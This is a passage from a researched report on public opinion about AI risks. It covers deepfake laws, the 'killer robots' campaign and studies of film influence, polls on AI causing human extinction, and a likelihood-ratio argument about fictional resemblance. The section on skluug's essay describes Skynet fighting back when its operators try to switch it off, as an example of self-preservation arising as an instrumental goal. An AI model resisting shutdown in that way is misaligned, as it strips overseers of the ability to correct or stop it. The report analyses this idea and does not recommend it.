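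California tried to go further in 2024 and lost in court. One of its new laws, AB 2839, banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content and required labels on parody. Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign ad using a clone of her voice, sued. The label would have filled the whole screen of his video. In October 2024, a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law, and in August 2025 he ruled that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because the state had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with true speech. That month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label such content, because federal law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

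Under these rulings, a law that covers only proven, intentional deception is easier to defend in court but applies to few ads, while a broader law is likely to cover satire. Gueorguieva and colleagues studied 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025 and found that those in states with AI election laws did not produce measurably less AI content overall, though candidates in federal races produced modestly less. However, their measure included routine material such as website text, most of which the laws allow, so the laws may have deterred some deceptive deepfakes without reducing the total.

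### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The harm to victims of deepfakes is much better documented outside elections. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classified 96 percent of them as pornography made without the consent of the people shown.

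The effect of an election deepfake is harder to trace than the harm from fraud or a sexual deepfake. A fraud victim's losses appear in bank records, and a woman who finds herself in a pornographic video can say what it did to her life. But ballots are secret, and a voter may not know which of a hundred messages influenced their vote. A sexual deepfake also does harm even if every viewer knows it is fake, so the argument that few people fall for deepfakes doesn't apply to it. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude fraud and sexual deepfakes from their argument. They note that better technology could make scams more convincing, whereas a crude fake is often enough for a partisan who wants to believe it.

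Survey questions about "false information" do not separate election manipulation from fraud. A highly concerned respondent may be thinking of a rigged election, or of a scammer who uses a cloned voice to phone a grandparent and ask for bail money. There is much better evidence for the voice-cloning scam.

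## Killer robots: do films cause the fear?

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Few people have seen one in action, but most know the version in films. In the *Terminator* series, which began in 1984, a hostile AI network sends a humanoid killing machine back in time. Journalists have used pictures of that machine for years to illustrate stories about military robots. Campaigners for a ban call the weapons "killer robots". Their critics say the campaigners have borrowed a fear that Hollywood created, and that people would worry less about autonomous weapons if they had never seen the films.

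### What the campaigners did

The political scientist Charli Carpenter collected these accusations in Good Authority's *The SkyNet factor* (2014). The *Forbes* writer Greg McNeal accused the campaign of "scare-mongering". In Geneva in May 2014, at a United Nations (UN) meeting of experts on the weapons, the roboticist Ronald Arkin said the campaign's position rested on "pathos" and "hype". Another speaker, Nils Melzer, opened with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective rather than demonise the weapons.

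Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Carpenter reports that the film references came before the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Journalists were already comparing military robots to the Terminator in 2007. When a group of worried scientists and philosophers later asked established disarmament organisations for help, the organisations refused, partly because they feared people would treat the subject as science fiction. Human Rights Watch and its allies did not launch the campaign until April 2013.

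By then the campaigners had decided they could not escape the comparison, so they adopted the name and tried to move quickly past it. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. They used "killer robots" in press releases because ordinary people understood it, but spoke to governments and military lawyers about "fully autonomous weapons" and "meaningful human control". According to Carpenter, supporters of the weapons mentioned the Terminator in the formal debate in Geneva, but no campaigner did. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter also attributes most of the science fiction framing to journalists and bloggers, and notes that film jokes can ease tension between people who disagree.

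Campaigners have a reason to deny exploiting fear, so their denials are weak evidence. The early refusals are more persuasive, because an organisation that wanted to exploit Hollywood's robots would hardly have turned the subject down. The campaign has used some fiction, though. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, quotes an interview about a video the campaign produced, in which small drones use cameras, facial recognition and explosives to hunt people. The video is meant to frighten, but its drones look nothing like the Terminator.

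### An experiment with 1,000 Americans

The name might still have frightened people, whatever the campaigners intended. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this in a survey of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, which they described on Good Authority, a political science website. Some respondents read about "killer robots" and others about autonomous weapons. Half the respondents also said which popular films and series they had seen, from a list that included several featuring killer robots, before giving their opinion of the weapons. The other half did so afterwards. If films cause the fear, people reminded of them first should be more opposed to the weapons.

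Across the whole sample, neither the weapons' name nor the film questions had a significant effect on how much people opposed the weapons. Carpenter had reported a similar result for the campaign, which got as much support when the survey called it the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" as when it described a campaign to ban fully autonomous weapons.

Opponents also rarely mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. Most gave moral reasons, such as the need for human judgement, the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a machine's mistakes, and the danger that a tyrant might use the machines. People do not always know where their opinions come from, but the pattern of opposition also suggests that films had little influence. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was most concentrated among the highly educated,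 the well-informed and the military, who have sources of information other than films.

These results count strongly against the claim that the campaign's label created the opposition. They are weaker evidence about the effect of films in general. Nearly everyone in the United States has come across the Terminator, so a question about films can only remind people of images they already know. Young and Carpenter had no comparison group of Americans who had grown up without such stories. If decades of films had made the whole population a little more afraid, they would have affected both halves of the sample equally, and the experiment could not have detected the change.

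Young and Carpenter found that people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons. Asking the film questions first strengthened opposition, but only among the most devoted viewers.

The researchers randomly chose who answered the film questions first, so the reminder of films may well have caused the extra opposition among devoted viewers. But they could not randomly assign how much science fiction people had watched, so that part of the result is only a correlation. People who already distrust intelligent machines may enjoy stories in which such machines go wrong, and devoted viewers may also read more about military technology. The effect appeared in one subgroup but not in the whole sample, which makes it more likely to be a fluke, so it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

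### Science fiction and attitudes to AI

Surveys about AI in general have not found that watching science fiction makes people hostile to it. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again about six months later. Both times they asked whether people supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money, and banning AI. Frequent viewers of science fiction were no more or less supportive than other people in the first interview, and their support had not changed differently by the second.

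The estimate is informative because its margin of error allows for a fall in support of only about a tenth of a point, on a five-point scale, between people who hardly ever watched science fiction and those who watched it nearly every day. However, the survey asked about all science fiction, including stories with helpful robots or no robots, so the effects of frightening and reassuring films could have cancelled each other out. Six months is also a short time to detect the effect of films that people may have first seen as children.

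Brewer and colleagues also asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, and they supported AI about as much as everyone else. The 13 percent who described AI as dangerous or out of control were less supportive, but watching science fiction did not make people more likely to describe it that way.

Viewing did seem to matter in combination with other habits. It was associated with a more favourable change in attitude among people who followed technology news, and a less favourable one among people who often discussed technology with friends, family or colleagues. Perhaps news coverage, which was mostly positive in 2020, reminded people of the friendly robots, while conversation reminded them of the menacing ones. But these combinations raised the share of variation that the analysis explained by less than one percentage point.

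An earlier experiment by James Bingaman and colleagues, which Brewer and colleagues summarise, also suggests that context matters. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw menacing images, such as Skynet, the hostile network from the *Terminator* films, with a text about AI getting out of control. It was highest among those who saw friendly robots with a text about progress. A film image may therefore strengthen the argument of a text it accompanies, at least briefly.

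Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. Of these, 228 thought AI could take over the world. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think so, but those who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically were 1.3 times as likely to believe in a takeover as those who thought it does not.

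The published counts behind that last figure work out at 24 percent of the people who found the portrayals realistic and 19 percent of those who found them unrealistic. That gap could easily arise by chance in groups of 455 and 175, so the statistically significant result Nader and colleagues report probably depends on respondents who took neither side. The people who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future. Among those with a definite view of that future, 83 percent were optimistic, compared with 64 percent of people who found the portrayals unrealistic. This is less surprising given that more people associated AI in entertainment with helpful robots (647) than with killer robots (527).

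Experiments with whole films are rare. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank*, a science fiction film about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief and his care robot, or a science fiction film without robots. Students who had watched the robot film had a clearer idea of what such a robot could do for an elderly person, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference had barely shrunk two weeks later. But on average they were no more willing to use one.

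Appel and colleagues also found an indirect link between watching the film and being willing to use robots. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robot, and those with a clearer idea tended to feel that robots fitted their principles and to be more willing to use them. Only the effect on clarity comes directly from the random assignment, since the later links are correlations. The study found no clear overall effect on willingness, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one, and a frightening film might have worked differently.

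Fiction can change political attitudes in other ways. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, although conventional wisdom predicted they would. The main effect of a story about a frightening machine may therefore be something other than fear of machines.

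### The imagination gap

Interviews can show how people use films when they think about the future. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) draws on interviews with 60 students in Budapest, 30 in 2021–22, before ChatGPT was released, and 30 in 2024–25. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics. The interviewers asked them to describe a very bad future with AI and robots and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students expected to happen. Unlike most surveys, this separates what people can imagine from what they think is likely.

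The students easily described bad futures in vivid detail, including uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. They often borrowed these from films, and about a third used a title as shorthand at some point. One answered the question about a bad future with just "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were mostly short and vague, such as better healthcare or robots doing the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the imagination gap and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures rather than a lack of hope.

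Students could draw on science fiction films without having watched them. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction, but 50 mentioned it without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, yet seven of those eight brought it up. One student said *The Terminator* had influenced them, though they had never seen it. This is a problem for surveys that compare viewers with non-viewers, since the non-viewers may know the same stories from jokes and pictures online.

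However, most students did not expect the futures they described. They thought films exaggerated real problems, and they expected milder versions, such as people becoming too dependent on machines. Many put the extreme scenarios 100 to 200 years away. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. A few reacted against the gloom of the films and became more positive about AI.

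This is compatible with the experiments by Carroll and by Sherman and colleagues, in which imagining an event made it seem more likely. The students could have pictured a robot uprising, raised their estimate of it a little and still thought it very improbable. Vicsek and Pinter did not collect probabilities before and after the exercise, so their interviews cannot show whether that happened.

The interviews also cannot establish how common the imagination gap is. Sixty students in one capital city do not represent Hungarians or people elsewhere, and older people may have grown up with different stories. The interviews also cannot show that films cause the gap. Disasters may be easier to describe than contentment on any subject, because a disaster has a plot. Researchers could test this by asking the same people about good and bad futures for medicine or farming, where films offer fewer ready-made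 catastrophes. The questions mentioned robots as well as AI, and the mention of robots may have brought films to mind.

Experience with AI tools seems to have weakened the films' influence. In the later interviews, students relied more on their own use of ChatGPT and similar tools, and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions. But the two rounds of interviews involved different people, and some students thought that a fluent chatbot made the old films more believable.

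### Fear, examples and dismissal

These studies give little support to the idea that films are a major direct cause of fear. The best evidence for it comes from the devoted viewers in Young and Carpenter's study, who were a small part of the public. Films may still have a slow effect on the whole culture, but studies that compare people within that culture cannot easily detect it.

The evidence fits better with the idea that fiction supplies examples. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, argues that people use the availability heuristic, and that they turn to stories because history contains few cases of a new technology threatening the world. Experts also draw on fiction. When the investor Ian Hogarth warned about advanced AI in the *Financial Times*, he used *Jurassic Park* as well as real research with dangerous viruses. Obozintsev found that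 changing how AI was presented had few effects on people's opinions, but participants' own words suggested that killer robots in films gave them a basis for understanding AI.

A stock of examples can still distort judgement, because it affects which harms people think of. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert pointed out that vivid stories make superhuman AI easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. Borrowed examples could also make film-like harms seem more probable, which may be one reason the German public rated loss of control as more likely than the experts did. But the Budapest students show that people can discount an example when they know it comes from a film.

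Fiction also gives people a reason to dismiss a harm. The disarmament organisations feared this when they turned the scientists down, and speakers in Geneva used *Terminator* references to make the campaign look hysterical. Vicsek and Pinter suggest, based on their interviews, that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because the concerns resemble film plots, but they did not measure this. Young and Carpenter's experiment provides some evidence against a strong effect. If the phrase "killer robots" had made the weapons sound silly, opposition should have fallen among people who read it, but it did not. Dismissal may matter more among diplomats and officials, who have their reputations to protect, than among people answering an anonymous survey.

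These influences can operate together. The same picture may make a subject memorable to a newspaper reader, embarrassing to a diplomat and more frightening to a science fiction fan, so the average effect on fear across all three could be close to zero. Whether resemblance to fiction is a good reason to doubt a claim is a separate question.

### The weapons in use and the UN talks

The autonomous weapons that existed by 2026 had little in common with the Terminator. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to strike targets independently had already been used in conflict zones, but only in a few cases. Such a drone doesn't need a human shape, consciousness or hatred of people. The main worries are that it will mistake a civilian for a soldier and that nobody will be held responsible.

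Much military AI does not fire weapons. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, notes that American defence officials also use film references to explain what is at stake. These references may distract attention from less dramatic uses, such as processing and analysing data and helping commanders make decisions. A system that suggests targets for an officer to approve could contribute to many deaths without meeting the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. People who picture only armed robots will probably not ask how carefully the officer checks those targets.

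Countries have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade without agreeing to binding rules. In *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, Travers (2026) described the Geneva conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 as a chance to lay the basis for a future agreement. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted negotiations to begin that year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them.

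The conference overran into Saturday and ended with a weaker agreement, to keep working towards a possible accord by 2028. The talks are held under a treaty whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States, which, like Russia, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. The UN's head of disarmament called the result a "significant achievement", while the campaign called it a "watered-down mandate".

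The killer robot image probably helped the campaign get attention. Carpenter thought the name affected media coverage even though it did not change public opinion. Reporters still use it in headlines, as in Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) and Foulkes' *Killer robots* (2026). Attention is useful for a subject that governments would otherwise leave to specialists, but nobody can know how much coverage a duller name would have attracted.

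The image may also have delayed the campaign. Carpenter dates scientists' first warnings to about six years before the campaign's launch, and established organisations stayed away partly because they feared ridicule. An earlier start would have given diplomats more time before armies began to use the weapons, though it might not have produced a treaty.

There is little sign that the film image of killer robots decided the outcome in 2026. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, so ridicule had not deterred them. Russia and the United States have military reasons, unrelated to films, to resist binding rules, and the consensus rule allowed a small minority to prevail.

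The image could do more harm over the next two years if it makes the weapons seem far off. The Budapest students placed their robot uprisings a century or more away, and people who think autonomous weapons are similarly distant may see no hurry to regulate them. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. Foulkes reports that humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy.

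## Human extinction: widely thought possible, rarely made a priority

Job losses, deepfakes and autonomous weapons already exist in some form, but human extinction has no early cases to examine. Even so, 27 percent of respondents thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI in a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues.

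The 25 percent in Jain's title are the voters who thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2 percent of all voters who thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7 percent of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with 5 or 6 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had very little to do with how highly voters ranked it.

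The two figures measure what voters expect and what they put first, not how worried they are. A voter who ranks AI third, behind the cost of living and healthcare, may still care about it.

### Why the percentages differ so much

Other pollsters have got very different answers. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) found that 53 percent of American adults thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. In summer 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction, and estimated that only 9 percent of the public would name AI. The most useful poll for explaining the differences is from April 2023, when YouGov asked 1,000 American adults a long series of questions about extinction.

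| Survey | Question | Time frame | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, US, 2025 | Is AI likely to destroy humanity? | "Some point in the future" | 53% |
| YouGov, US, 2023 | Are you concerned that AI will end humanity? | Not stated | 46% |
| YouGov, US, 2023 | Is AI likely to end humanity? | Not stated | 44% |
| Jain, US voters, 2026 | Is extinction because of AI likely? | Not stated | 27% |
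| Rethink Priorities, Britain, 2024 | Which three things are most likely to cause extinction? | 100 years | 9% |

The time frame can greatly change the answer. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 18 percent thought the human race was likely to end within ten years, from any cause, and 51 percent thought so for the next thousand years. "Some point in the future" sets no limit, so Yahoo/YouGov's 53 percent could include people who expect AI to end humanity in 2900 but have no reason to vote on the issue this year.

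The answer options also affect the results. Yahoo/YouGov's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 100 percent, even though 13 percent said they were not sure on the previous question, about whether AI would be good or bad for humanity. People with no real opinion about extinction therefore seem to have had to choose one answer or the other.

Some respondents probably leaned towards "likely" whatever the statement was. Yahoo/YouGov listed five predictions about AI, and a majority called each one likely. Sixty-one percent thought AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. At least 24 percent must have called both likely, although the two are hard to reconcile. More oddly, only 47 percent said AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative, so at least 6 percent said AI would probably destroy humanity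 but did not say its effect would be mostly negative.

People also give higher answers about extinction when a cause is named. Before YouGov showed respondents a list of causes, 43 percent were concerned about the human race ending. Later, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending it, and 66 percent about nuclear weapons. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. Strictly speaking, these answers aren't mistaken, because concern is not a probability. But 70 percent also thought nuclear weapons were likely to wipe out humanity, while only 51 percent thought extinction from any cause was likely within a thousand years. Those two results are consistent only if many people were thinking of a nuclear war more than a thousand years from now.

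The British survey avoided this problem by suggesting no causes. Respondents most often named climate change (58 percent), followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction (42), pandemics (37) and cosmic events such as asteroids (25). When YouGov let British adults pick up to three causes from a list in 2023, 17 percent picked AI or robots, nearly twice the unprompted figure, while 38 percent picked climate change. Rethink Priorities points out that almost all of its own respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's gave about two. The extra answers should have raised every unprompted figure, yet AI's was still lower than with the list.

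An open question measures what comes to mind, so it almost directly tests availability. AI apparently does not come to mind as a cause of extinction for most British people, but some find it plausible once a pollster mentions it. Rethink Priorities also suggests that people may think of AI but leave it out because they would feel silly writing it down. The 9 percent counts only people's first three answers, so, like the UCL question about one greatest worry, it doesn't measure how many think AI could end humanity. In an earlier American survey by the same organisation, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15 percent, although the most common answer was about 1 percent.

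Wording does not change everything. Before the April 2023 poll, YouGov had asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about AI ending the human race, right after a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics objected that this primed people to worry. YouGov moved the question, added eight other causes and let people say that extinction from AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. Concern came out at 46 percent both times. YouGov (2025) later recorded 37 percent in March 2025 and 43 percent in June. The margin of error on the June figure is about four points, so chance could account for much of that rise, and there is no sign of a steady climb in these years. (Concern was higher in some polls from September 2026, when Quinnipiac University put it at 73 percent with a different question.)

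Together, the polls suggest that the belief is widespread but shallow. Many of the voters who tick "likely" may be expressing a general unease about AI, and would not have raised extinction themselves. This seems more likely than what Jain's title implies, that a quarter of voters firmly expect extinction and are unconcerned.

### Why people rejected the 2023 statement

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI researchers and executives signed it. Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed.

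For Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, David Moss and colleagues asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the statement and why. They then sorted the replies of the 342 who disagreed by the reasons given. A reply could count towards several reasons or none.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
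| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

People most often objected to the priority the statement gave AI, rather than to the idea that AI poses a risk. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Others said that climate change was closer or already happening. People under the median age were more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43 versus 28 percent). This objection was easy to raise because the statement named two other dangers, so a claim only that AI might cause extinction could well have drawn different objections. Some people who rejected the statement still wanted AI to be carefully monitored.

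Those who said "not yet" often treated it as a complete argument. One complained that Siri could not reliably take down a text message. Another recalled writing a 1984 paper about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later". Moss notes that the conclusion needs further premises, such as that AI will not become dangerous soon, or that there will be time to respond when it does. "Not yet" is also a less accurate description of the technology now than it was in 2023. Chatbots then mostly produced text, whereas the AI agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

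Only about ten people dismissed the fear as science fiction. This figure is a minimum, because Moss and colleagues counted only explicit mentions, and they list a reply about "catastrophic fairy tales" as an example of a different theme. People may also have cited "other priorities" because it sounded more respectable, or may not have known their real reasons. The sample came from an online panel and was not weighted to match the population. Even so, the replies suggest that resemblance to films is a minor reason for public disagreement, at least among the reasons people are willing to give.

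### Doom headlines and present harms

Some critics of extinction warnings object instead that the warnings draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's summary of their 2025 paper, some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

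The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them much more throughout. Present harms also rank higher in polls. In YouGov's survey on technology in general, 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation, and 41 percent were concerned about a technology ending the human race.

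This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that each person has a fixed supply of worry and extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence on whether the warnings distract governments. A participant can raise both answers on a questionnaire without giving anything up, but a parliament has limited time and a regulator has limited staff. Hoes and Gilardi measured how worrying people found the harms, while the critics are mostly concerned about which harms become priorities. The participants also read only a few headlines in one sitting, which is very different from being exposed to years of coverage.

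### Why extinction messages fail to mobilise people

If warnings do raise concern, it is puzzling that so little political pressure has followed. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) offer three psychological explanations in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly improving AI feel unreal. And they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The researchers link the last of these to the self-reference effect, the tendency to remember information better when it relates to oneself.

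They also tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

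Forcing people to choose stops them from rating everything highly, but it produces only a ranking. The weakest of the six themes could still move some people to act, and the test had no control group that saw no message. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction. One badly received message, about an AI therapist, was enough to lower the average for mental health.

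Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the psychological explanations from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. The other data allow a rough check, and the idea that people avoid thinking about death fits them least well. If reminders of death made people turn away, they should also avoid thinking about nuclear war and pandemics, yet these are among the threats people name first and worry about most. The children theme did well partly because of news about teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, even though that news is also a reminder of death. And participants in the Zurich experiments became more concerned after reading about catastrophe, whereas a defensive reaction should have made them less concerned.

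Misjudged growth could explain some of the "not yet" replies to the 2023 statement, but people can think dangerous AI is far off for other reasons. In Yahoo/YouGov's poll, 64 percent of respondents thought AI would eventually be able to perform any intellectual task a human can, though they may well doubt that this will happen soon.

The explanation that best fits the data is that people lack a personal connection to the danger. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical until voters feel its effects, and reports that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war is different because the campaigners of the 1950s and 1960s had lived through the bombing of cities. However, a personal stake does not guarantee action. In the researchers' own focus groups,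 people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

A larger experiment casts more doubt on the idea that concrete harms mobilise people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation, attributed to a fictitious politician, that was pessimistic (fewer jobs and worse working conditions), optimistic or balanced. A control group read no statement. Everyone could then choose a petition and follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

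The pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64 percent in the control group. But overall, the political statements made people less willing to sign a petition, and the optimistic and balanced ones lowered willingness by about three points. Across the sample, almost 43 percent said they intended to sign, but only around 3 percent did.

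None of these statements concerned extinction, so the experiment cannot show whether jobs or extinction is the better subject for a campaign. It does show that stated intentions are a poor guide to what people do, and Trippenbach and colleagues measured only stated preferences. Their advice to talk about jobs and children may still be right, since extinction did badly with nearly every group they tested. But the explanation could be simpler than theirs. People give priority to problems that seem both urgent and fixable, so someone who expects extinction far in the future, or who cannot think of anything a government could do about it, has reason to put the cost of living first.

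### "It sounds like science fiction, so it is false"

Few members of the public gave science fiction as their reason for rejecting the 2023 statement, but the objection is common in public debate. To avoid it, people who warn about AI often insist that the real danger is nothing like *The Terminator*. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who goes by skluug argues that this is a mistake, because the resemblance is real.

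Skluug reduces the case for concern to two claims, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. Films about dangerous AI depend on the same two claims. Skynet, the network in *The Terminator*, attacks when its operators panic and try to switch it off, not out of hatred. This is an example of instrumental convergence, with self-preservation as the sub-goal. Skynet therefore does not fit the contrast advocates often draw between film robots that hate humanity and a real system that would harm people only because they stood in the way of its goals.

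Skluug accepts that the Terminator films get other things wrong. Time travel is absurd, and the war is far too even, because an immediate victory for the machines would leave no plot. Some researchers also expect a slower, more confusing failure than the films show. Skluug thinks the real danger would be "worse than Terminator" where intelligence is concerned. Denying the resemblance can backfire, because a listener who is told to forget the film and then hears about machines killing everyone will wonder what the difference is.

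A resemblance to fiction can be real without being evidence, however. The way to check is to work out its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and the evidence is that the predicted catastrophe looks like a famous film. The rule for updating a belief is:

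odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Suppose someone starts with a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, a common answer among AI researchers in 2023, which is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose also that films had a 90 percent chance of anticipating the danger if it is real, and an 80 percent chance of telling the same story if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 80, or 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 19, which is a probability of about 5.6 percent.

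| | Chance of a matching film if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films slightly favour real dangers | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| Films favour false dangers | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 3.4% |
| What a confident dismissal needs | 1.9% | 100% | 0.019 | 0.1% |

The last row is the most important. To lower the estimate from 5 percent to one in a thousand just because the danger resembles a film, the sceptic has to believe that a real danger from AI would have less than a 2 percent chance of looking like one. That is very hard to defend, given how many films there are about dangerous machines. The reports from Wuhan in January 2020 resembled Steven Soderbergh's *Contagion* (2011), a film about a deadly new virus, but that would have been a bad reason to ignore them.

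The ratio is probably close to 1, because writers tell stories about rebellious machines for reasons that have little to do with computing. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robots wipe out humanity. Čapek wrote it in 1920, before anyone had built an electronic computer, so he cannot have known anything about how machine learning would behave. The same point limits what skluug's essay can prove. If the two claims about power and goals are sound, they are a reason to worry, and the film's existence adds almost nothing to them.

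To count a prediction's resemblance to a film as extra evidence against it, a sceptic would have to show that film-like predictions fail more often than other predictions with equally good arguments behind them. Most film catastrophes, such as alien invasions, never happen, but neither do most predicted catastrophes that nobody has filmed, and the low starting probability already allows for that.

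Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the dangers of AI, has warned against using fiction as evidence for them. In a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence, he argued that a story is not a sample of what happens, because its author picks the events, usually to entertain. Nobody should therefore conclude that AI will turn on people because it does in *The Matrix*. He also thought stories do damage even when nobody believes them, because they set the starting point for discussion. People then debate how far reality will differ from the film and ignore possibilities that no film has covered.

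In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a related error he called good-story bias. If films and novels shape what people find plausible, they will overestimate dangers that make good stories and underestimate dull ones. Hardly anyone makes a film in which humanity dies out suddenly, without warning and without a hero, so that outcome seems far-fetched even if it is more likely than a war against robots. This fits with what Sherman and colleagues found, that people rated a disease as less likely when they struggled to imagine its symptoms.

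Correcting for this bias should lower confidence in cinematic details, such as humanoid soldiers and a human resistance, and raise confidence in abstract outcomes that would bore an audience, so it does not simply reduce the estimated risk from AI.

### Whether stories shaped the experts' ideas

People who doubt their own intuitions about AI may defer to researchers who have warned of extinction. The sceptic's best reply is that researchers also watch films, and if stories gave them the idea, their warnings are weaker evidence than they seem.

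In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published the classic early argument about machines that design better machines. He remarked in the same paper that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously, and he later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay popularised the idea of a technological "singularity", was both a computer scientist and a science fiction novelist. These connections make it hard to maintain that the arguments and science fiction developed separately, though they do not show that fiction produced the arguments.

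By the same arithmetic, the reply can at most cancel the effect of experts' warnings. It cannot push the estimate below where it stood before anyone heard them. Suppose the estimate starts at 5 percent, and experts are three times as likely to warn of extinction if the danger is real as if it is not. Their warnings then raise the estimate to about 14 percent. If stories make experts prone to false alarms, so that they are only one and a half times as likely to warn when the danger is real, the estimate rises to about 7 percent. If they would give the same warning either way, it stays at 5 percent.

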